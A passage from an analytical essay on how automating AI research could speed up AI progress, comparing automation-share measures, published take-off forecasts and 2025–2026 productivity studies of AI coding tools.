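| 5 | 50% | 2 | 72% | 3.6 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 | 87% | 7.7 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | no limit | 92% | 13 |
| 18 | 100% | no limit | 99% | 100 |

The first company takes five years to double its research speed. The speed then doubles in the ninth year alone, and a year later it has no limit. At the second company, research gets 29% faster every year. Someone who tracked only the automated share there would think automation was slowing to a stop, because the share rises 23 points in the first year and about two in the tenth.

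These shapes depend on the formula as well as the path. If AI does its part only ten times as fast as people, the first company's speed-up is 5.3 in year 9 and 10 in year 10, which is a big change but not an explosion. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), the steadily rising share gives smooth exponential growth.

Either measure could plausibly rise steadily. The share of tasks automated does so if each new model automates about as many additional tasks as the one before. The number of nines does so if each new model automates the same fraction of the tasks people still do. I don't know of a good theoretical reason to expect either pattern.

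### Extrapolating Anthropic's index

The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, which appears to be the latest figure Anthropic has published. If we treat "under 1%" as 1%, we can extend the trend by assuming that either the share or the number of nines keeps rising steadily.

A third option is the log-odds, the logarithm of *f*/(1 − *f*). When the log-odds rise steadily, the share follows the S-shaped curve often seen in the spread of new technologies, rising slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near 100%.

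| What rises steadily | February 2027 | August 2027 | Date of 90% | Date of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 92% | 99.8% | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Share | 51% | 76% | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Nines | 45% | 59% | Early 2030 | Early 2034 |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. Each of these curves has two adjustable numbers, so each can pass exactly through any two points, and the data give no reason to prefer one over another. The curves' dates for 90% are three years apart, and their dates for 99% are nearly seven years apart.

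The log-odds curve predicts about 92% for February 2027, while the steady share and the steady nines both predict around half, so a value for that month would test the log-odds curve. It would do little to distinguish between the other two, because their predictions are only six points apart, and a change in how Anthropic's models rate the work could easily produce a gap that size.

The estimates also depend on the starting date and value. Reuters dated the 1% to March, which leaves one month less for the same rise. With that date, the log-odds curve reaches 90% around New Year, the steady share in September 2027, and the steady nines in mid-2029. If "under 1%" meant 0.1% in February, the log-odds curve would pass 90% in late November 2026, while the other two dates would barely change.

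Even the right date for 90% wouldn't reveal the speed-up, which also depends on supervision. If supervision takes a tenth of the original hours, leading 90% of the work saves 81% of the hours and makes people's research 5.3 times as fast. If supervision takes half the hours, the speed-up is only 1.8. (Both figures ignore any help with the other 10%.)

### What each view predicts

Suppose a research project takes a year because its ten best researchers need a year to make all the decisions. The other 990 people work alongside them and always finish in time. If AI replaces the 990, it has automated 99% of the jobs, but the project still takes a year. If AI then replaces the ten and decides 50 times as fast, the project takes about a week.

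Someone who thinks that top contributors set the pace, and that AI will replace them last, should expect companies to announce 80%, 90% and 99% automation while progress speeds up much less than those figures suggest. The big change would come within months, when AI became able to do what those ten people do.

On the gradual view, progress would visibly accelerate long before that. If AI first saves each of the ten half their hours, by reading papers or analysing results for them, the project would take only six months while all ten still have jobs. Progress would also speed up early if some of the 990 could learn to make the decisions, or if extra experiments could partly make up for poor ones. Outsiders would see models improving faster while people were still in charge, so they would have some warning.

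So even if the top contributors set the pace, the change could still be gradual, depending on whether AI takes over their work piece by piece or only all at once.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for gradual change in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that does a valuable job extremely well, somebody will probably build one that does it slightly worse, and that this earlier AI will already be worth a lot of money. Because many companies will be looking for improvements, a single company is unlikely to find an enormous one that everyone else has missed.

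Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow take-off would involve fast growth, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. This test may miss a large acceleration inside AI companies, because such an acceleration needn't raise world output much at first.

People who expect abrupt change often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have built cities and computers. If a modest change in the brain made that much difference, a modest change in an AI might too. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could produce a huge gain that evolution had neglected. AI companies constantly select for useful abilities, so they should find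 the intermediate stages.

### The step from 99% to 100%

Christiano came to think that removing the last people from a process won't suddenly speed it up, because by then they will be improving its output only modestly. He had once been persuaded by an argument for a sudden jump, based on the formula 1/(1 − *f*). Research that is 99% automated can go at most 100 times as fast as before, but at 100% the limit disappears, which seems to allow a jump when the last people leave.

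For example, at a hypothetical company, people working with AI do research at 100 times the old pace, and can't go faster because a person has to choose every experiment. AI working alone could run 1,000 times as many experiments as people used to, but it chooses so badly that each one yields 1% as much progress. AI alone would therefore work at only ten times the old pace, so the company keeps its human researchers.

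Research by AI alone speeds up as AI gets better at choosing experiments. When its experiments are 5% as useful as those an expert would choose, AI alone does research at 50 times the old pace. At 10% it reaches 100 times, and the company can let the last people go without changing the pace. Research keeps accelerating after that, but only as fast as AI's judgement improves.

The argument fails if experiments are worthless until AI chooses them as well as an expert would. The pace would then stay at 100 until AI reached that level, and jump to 1,000. In Ruthenis's example of a random-text generator, nearly all the value comes from the choosing. Actual AI systems seem to fall somewhere between that example and what the argument assumes. On the *TASTE* test described earlier, the best model scored between guessing and human researchers, which is weak evidence that judgement improves gradually.

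Gradual change can also be fast. In the example, going from 10% of an expert's usefulness to 100% makes research ten times faster without a jump. If that took two months, someone outside the company would probably call it sudden.

A company may also keep people in the process after it no longer needs them, to check the work or because the law requires it. If the company in the example waited until AI's choices were half as good as an expert's, research would go from 100 to 500 times the old pace on the day it took people out. The company's policy causes this jump, and a policy can also prevent one.

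### Published forecasts

The earliest forecasts allowed for extremely fast change. Forethought notes that in 2013 Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds", and that in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought a take-off lasting days or weeks was plausible. Later forecasters wrote down models, so we can see what they assumed about automation.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) covers the period from when AI could do 20% of people's cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. The most prominent recent forecast is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The table compares these with three forecasts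 from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Path of automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | About three years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), for *AI 2027* | A series of milestones, starting with a superhuman coder | About a year to artificial superintelligence |
| Forethought | AI does all AI research from the start | About a 60% chance of at least three years' progress within one year |
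| Chan, Winter and colleagues | AI does all AI research from the start | Ten times today's pace after about 1.5 years |
| Jones and Tonetti | About 2% of people's remaining tasks a year, in the historical record | Output 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% by 2060 |

Davidson's three years and the single year in *AI 2027* aren't directly comparable, but they are closer than they look because the forecasts start at different points. *AI 2027* counts its year from the superhuman coder, whose fivefold speed-up leaves at most 20% of the work at human speed. Davidson's share starts at 20%, and if it rose steadily to 100% over three years, the last 20 points would take nine months. This comparison is rough, since Davidson counts tasks across the whole economy.

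#### From 20% to 100%

In Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as effective training compute grows. His central guess is that doing all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much compute as doing the first 20%. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, according to Forethought, so closing that gap would take about four years without any acceleration. Rising investment and AI's help with research shorten that time.

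In the model, a specific amount of compute is enough to automate the last task, so the share of tasks automated reaches 100%, and the number of nines becomes infinite, on a particular date. If the gap were 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold, the baseline would halve to two years. Davidson's forecast therefore depends heavily on how much harder the hardest tasks are than the easy ones. The LessWrong commenters were arguing about a similar question.

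#### Starting from full automation

Forethought's forecast begins at full automation, with the same 900-fold increase in labour that its interviewees considered. It assumes computing power stays constant and nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons. Forethought gives about a 40% chance of at least three years' progress within four months, and about a 20% chance of ten years' progress within a year. It thinks 30 years' progress in one year would require a major change in how people build AI.

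"Three years' progress" means three years of progress at recent rates, and half of that progress came from more computing power. In the model, all progress has to come from software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

Forethought's central estimate is that full automation would make software progress about eight times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a range of 2 to 32 times. At that pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress, even if research never accelerated again.

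The feedback loop speeds up progress only modestly. Forethought's central estimate of the returns to research is 1.2, but in its model the returns fall with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at an ultimate limit. If efficiency can improve ten-billion-fold before then, which is about 33 doublings, the returns fall below 1 after the first six doublings. Those six take a little over two months, and progress slows after that. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 for extra researchers, the pace peaks only about 13% above where it started.

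In this central case, most of the take-off comes from the initial speed-up. That speed-up is measured against the pace of research from 2020 to 2024, so some of it could come before full automation. If research were already four times as fast just before AI took over the last task, full automation would only double the pace. Forethought also ran a version in which AI's contribution grows gradually beforehand, and found that its broad conclusions held. It describes the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

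#### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They mention tentative extrapolations of METR's time horizons, under which AI could do months-long research projects by mid-2028. AI's effect on productivity has not yet reached the level needed to set off an intelligence explosion, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

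Their calculation of what follows full automation uses the Jones equation from earlier.

1. Averages from three fields of AI research give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to *A*^0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements take to double training efficiency today.
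4. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now. But the ninth doubling takes only two weeks, while a large training run can take three months or more. If the pattern continued, the infinitely many remaining doublings would all fit into less than two more months. The paper acknowledges that long training runs and a lack of computing power could slow progress, and the tenfold figure holds only if they don't.

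I'm more sceptical of the value of 1.40 for λ, which should be at most 1. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 1 and the returns to research stay the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes almost two years, or more than three and a half if λ is 0.5.

However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump at full automation. The paper estimates that one leading company's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. Such a large increase in the workforce should speed up research immediately, unless experiments are the bottleneck. Forethought attributes most of its take-off to this initial jump, which Chan, Winter and colleagues leave out, so the two forecasts agree less than their similar conclusions suggest.

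#### The slow forecast

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti base their projections on the history of machines in the American economy. They expect growth to accelerate for at least 75 years and to reach 5% a year or more in every scenario they consider. The acceleration is very slow, however, because the tasks that people still do hold back everything else.

In one simulated future, machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite in finite time. In a second, people keep a small set of tasks forever, and growth eventually falls back to the slow rate at which people themselves improve. A third is in between. Output per person is very similar in all three for the next 75 years.

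This makes sense at the historical rate of automation. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people would still do 22% of today's human tasks after 75 years. Automation speeds up in the model, so the model's figure would be lower, but the dispute about the last 1% would still be a long way off.

Automating two per cent of the remaining tasks each year adds about 0.009 nines a year. Based on its two published values, Anthropic's index has been rising by 0.25 nines a year, nearly 30 times as fast, and Tadepalli's estimate for AI research is half a nine a year from better software alone. These figures describe different kinds of work, and the index counts work that people still supervise. Even so, most of the gap between the economists' forecast and the others comes from the assumption about how fast the remaining tasks disappear. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers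 are very preliminary and likely to change.

### How much automation doubles the pace

Forecasters disagree about how much more productive people must become to double the pace of overall AI progress, which would be a clear sign of take-off. The question became urgent in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the estimate, worked out what it would imply in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

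Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, though Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra settles on a labour speed-up of roughly tenfold, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

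Cotra compares the tenfold increase to researchers who live through ten working days for every day that passes outside, rather than to ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a lower estimate, a guess that progress doubles when people work about five times as fast. It also includes two other estimates for comparison. The AI Futures Project's model implies about eight times, by Redwood's reading, and Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it was then seeing. The last two columns of the table show each estimate converted with the formula 1/(1 − *f*).

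| Estimate | Speed-up of people's work that doubles overall progress | Share automated | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 80% | 0.7 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 87.5% | 0.9 |
| Cotra | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 97.5% | 1.6 |

Redwood estimates that the pace of progress has doubled by the time AI does 80% of the work, while Anthropic puts that share at 97.5%. On Anthropic's estimate, the pace would change rather little until automation was nearly complete. The conversion from share to pace assumes that AI speeds up progress only by saving people time. AI that also helped people choose better experiments could double the pace at a lower share of automation.

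Progress after the first doubling depends on whether the acceleration compounds. The next year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace stays doubled, and a little over four if it doubles again every six months. Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about full recursive self-improvement (RSI) and considers METR's result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

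The word "naive" matters because METR compared only one recent period with one earlier period. This comparison can show that the pace changed, but not that it will keep changing. Choosing between compounding and a steady doubled pace requires at least one more measurement, as does choosing between the curves for Anthropic's index.

### Progress that looks linear or exponential

Toby Ord's point about chess ratings also applies to AI forecasts, because the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a company that makes two years' progress in one year raises it 100-fold. This speed-up can be reported as twofold, because the slope on a logarithmic scale has doubled, or as tenfold, because the yearly multiple on an ordinary scale is ten times what it was.

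Forethought's unit, years of progress at recent rates, partly avoids this problem. If a company's next model reaches in six months the level that the old trend would have reached in twelve, that stays true on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. But the unit helps only as far as the old trend was observed. Beyond that, someone has to extend the trend, and the result depends on which scale they extend it on, since a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another.

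METR's estimate measures progress in points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because the recent models are better than any from the earlier period, the estimate depends on points being equally hard to gain at different levels of the index. If points near the top are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress will look like an acceleration, and if they are harder to gain, the true acceleration is larger than the estimate.

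## Checking the estimates against the record of 2025 and 2026

If AI did 80% of all research work at no cost and people did the rest, research would go five times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), with AI making each of its tasks ten times as productive, research would go about six times as fast. Automating 80% of research would therefore speed it up a lot by either measure.

AI now writes more than 80% of the code at Anthropic and about 90% of the code changes at another company, described below. Researchers have measured gains in finished work ranging from a few per cent to roughly 100%.

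### Individual developers

METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time.

In February 2026, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had also taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of 1.2. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

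These figures are probably too low, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers wouldn't take part if they had to do half their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR treats the estimates as a likely lower bound and calls them very weak evidence about how much the speed-up has grown.

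Other methods give upper bounds. METR (2026) examined transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated that they finished the assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, someone who did half their work 13 times as fast and the rest at their usual speed would get 1.9 times as much done. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long the work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of unassisted work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is an upper bound on the speedup because they would have chosen to build less without AI.

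In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. In retrospect, respondents estimated 1.3 times as much value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. They may have differed from the trial's participants, but the disagreement is a reason to discount the respondents' estimate of 2 times for March 2026.

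#### Losing a better model for 19 days

On 12 June 2026, an American export-control order cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the ban as a natural experiment. Most of the 297 affected developers in the study switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

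Hua counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone has to accept, or "merge". The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3. For five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, the corresponding change was −0.9 points.

But the share merged could hardly have risen. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, and in a sample from the Fable 5 study, 95% of merges were by the pull request's own author. The number merged per week had more room to grow. Across six upgrades it rose by 2.4% relative to developers who didn't switch, and the upper end of the interval was only 10.2%. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require a 15% gain in research productivity from a single point on the Epoch index. A week of public coding is a poor stand-in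 for months of AI research, but the result is evidence against the idea that each new model quickly makes its users much more productive.

### A company that doubled its output, and software that didn't ship

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI's work.

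When *f* is 90%, the formula 1/(1 − *f*) predicts a tenfold speed-up. A speed-up of 2.09 times corresponds to AI saving 52% of the hours, which is 0.3 nines instead of one. Some of the increase may have had other causes. When He and colleagues compared each developer with co-workers in the same month, they attributed a speed-up of 1.46 times to AI, equivalent to saving 32% of the hours. Two stricter methods compare people who had adopted AI only with people who hadn't yet. They put the average effect of adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither figure is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate a gain that grows with use.

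The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The conditions were unusually good, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so other companies would probably see smaller gains. Even at this company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

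A pull request is still an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, through to released software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI have tools that the data don't show. The table shows output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been, after a developer has adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

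| Output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Measuring the speed-up in lines of code would overstate the increase in releases 13-fold. The gains shrink further after release. On four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

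Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution that fits their data is 0.25, well below the 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. With σ = 0.25 and free AI, the earlier formulas give a speed-up of 2.2 from 90% automation if people can't move to the remaining tasks, and 22 if they can. The lower number is close to what the company with the target achieved. The match is partly luck, because the formulas treat all tasks alike and Demirer and colleagues' model doesn't, but it suggests that freed time mostly hasn't gone to the work that holds up releases.

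The gap between AI's share of the work and the gain in output is even wider in an earlier dataset. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and this has raised programmers' output by 3.6%. If writing functions were programmers' whole job and AI's share took them no time, their output would rise by 41%.

### AI research at OpenAI

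Ordinary software companies mostly don't do AI research, so what happens inside the AI companies matters more. In September, people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to that month's report, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own.

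| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a gain of about 0.15 nines, or 0.26 nines a year. That is close to the 0.25 nines a year for Anthropic's index, although the two companies measure different things.

A success rate of 35% saves less than 35% of the hours, because someone has to check each attempt. If a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and checking an attempt took a tenth as long as doing the task, the agents would save a quarter of the hours and speed the work up by a third. Success rates also vary widely between tasks: agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

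OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that 60 people with agents produce as much as 100 without them, a 1.7-fold speed-up. That is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, perhaps because people think harder about a question on losing colleagues than about one on productivity.

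The agents also cost money. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or about $50,000 over 21 working days. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower, but at that scale the naive prediction's assumption of "no cost" is no longer a harmless simplification.

#### Naam's objection to the forecasts

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that agents' performance on real work at OpenAI and Google contradicts the best-known forecasts. By his reading, the length of real internal tasks that agents complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's time horizons predicts, and the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to benchmarks, which have to use tasks that a computer can score and so leave out much of what makes real work messy. He makes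 little use of Anthropic's data because the company hasn't published enough detail.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how much of somebody's job an agent can take over, and Tadepalli's estimate of half a nine a year depends on using it that way. The choice of an 80% success rate matters, though. OpenAI's agents nearly tripled their success on tasks of four to eight hours, but progress on such long tasks hardly moves an 80% horizon, which depends on short tasks that agents almost always finish. An agent that succeeds 35% of the time can still save a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot.

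Researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Hua looked for this among public developers and found that the length of task descriptions, the number of files involved and the share of new features did not change after an upgrade. Researchers at OpenAI may behave differently over several months. A stronger objection is that we can't infer from slow growth in task length how fast the models themselves are improving, which others have tried to measure directly.

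### The pace of AI progress

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 16 points a year. So the one clear acceleration came in 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Epoch links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The public index rose at nearly the same rate throughout 2025 and 2026, while AI came to write most of Anthropic's code.

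The evidence from inside Anthropic looks different. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be leading an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's own assessments earlier in the year had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. By September, according to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 was about twice its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3, and judged that AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

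Much of the difference from the public index comes from unreleased models. Including Anthropic's internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the trend did not change. The public index also follows whichever company is ahead, so a company that is catching up can speed up for a while without steepening the index's trend.

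If METR is right and AI accounts for half of the increase, progress would be 1.5 times as fast. By the rough conversion in the last section, that would require software to improve 1.75 to 2 times as fast and people's work to go about 3 to 4 times as fast. This agrees with the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, but it is much more than the 1.15 to 1.7 calculated earlier from the index of work that Claude "leads". A pace of 1.3, at the bottom of METR's interval, would fit the index well enough. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

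The share of code therefore predicts too large a speed-up, and the share of work that Claude leads may predict too small a one.

### Why the speed-ups differ from the shares

Five explanations could account for gains that fall short of the headline shares, and more than one may be true. They have different consequences for the two measures.

| Explanation | What follows for the two measures | What would single it out |
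|---|---|---|
| Human judgement is the bottleneck | The logarithmic measure is the better guide, if it covers the hours spent on judgement | Work queues for experienced people, and adding a few of them speeds everything up |
| Computing power is scarce | Both overstate the speed-up, and each extra nine adds less | Finished code waits for chips, and research that needs few chips speeds up most |
| The share counts easy work | Both work once someone recounts in hours, but the error is larger in nines | A fixed set of projects still takes people most of the hours it used to |
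| Ideas are getting harder to find | Both can predict the amount of research correctly and still overstate progress | Teams finish more experiments and gain less from each |
| Gains take time to show | Both describe the eventual speed-up, and early comparisons are too low | Output keeps rising although the share and the models stay the same |

The best direct evidence of a human bottleneck comes from code review at the company with the target. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by having people review a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers covered 84% by the end.

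Surprisingly little seems to have gone wrong. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they weren't especially likely to fix bugs soon after an AI-written change. These coarse checks can miss slow damage to the code. Still, if they are right, some of the human work that looked like a bottleneck was a habit the company could drop. A company that automates the routine work around a decision nobody can skip, such as which model to train next, couldn't drop that decision too.

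Scarce computing power can't explain the results at ordinary software companies, which need few chips to test a change and still fell far short of the naive prediction. Scarce computing power could matter at AI companies. OpenAI's researchers said in a survey that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents, which they probably wouldn't do if chips were the only thing holding them back. But this was only a survey answer, and chips could still be an important limit even if the researchers would make that trade.

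The best-supported explanation is that AI has mostly done the easy work. Lines of code rose 17-fold while releases rose 30%, and the company where AI wrote 90% of pull requests produced about as much as if AI had saved about half the hours or less. Hua suspects that better models had no visible effect for the same reason, since developers mostly give agents tasks that the previous model could already do. In the earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. This explanation doesn't settle whether the remaining work is especially difficult or there is just a lot of it, and only the first would support the view that top contributors set the pace.

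If new ideas are getting harder to find, that can't explain a shortage of merged code or released apps, but it could explain why the public index has risen in a straight line. The index has kept rising by 14 points a year only because AI companies kept adding people and chips. If each point takes more research than the last, AI could be speeding up research considerably without bending the line upward. According to thezvi, METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, which counts against this explanation at the only company anyone has examined closely.

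There is fairly good evidence that the gains from AI take months to appear in full. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. In a month-by-month version of the analysis, the gain was 51% after three months, 55% after six and 99% after nine. Hua's week-to-week comparisons would miss nearly all of that.

Those months also brought better models and much heavier use. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. As a check, they inserted a fake model release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The formula 1/(1 − *f*) also predicts a late surge in output as the share approaches 90%, so the timing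 alone isn't enough to distinguish delay from the logarithmic measure. If output keeps climbing through 2027 while the share stays near 90% and the models don't change, delay becomes the better explanation.

The most useful records of AI research would show how researchers spend their hours, how chips are used, and how much each experiment improves the models. Chan and colleagues' proposed metrics cover the first two, and outside researchers can roughly estimate the use of computing power from public sources. METR examined possible bottlenecks at Anthropic from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.
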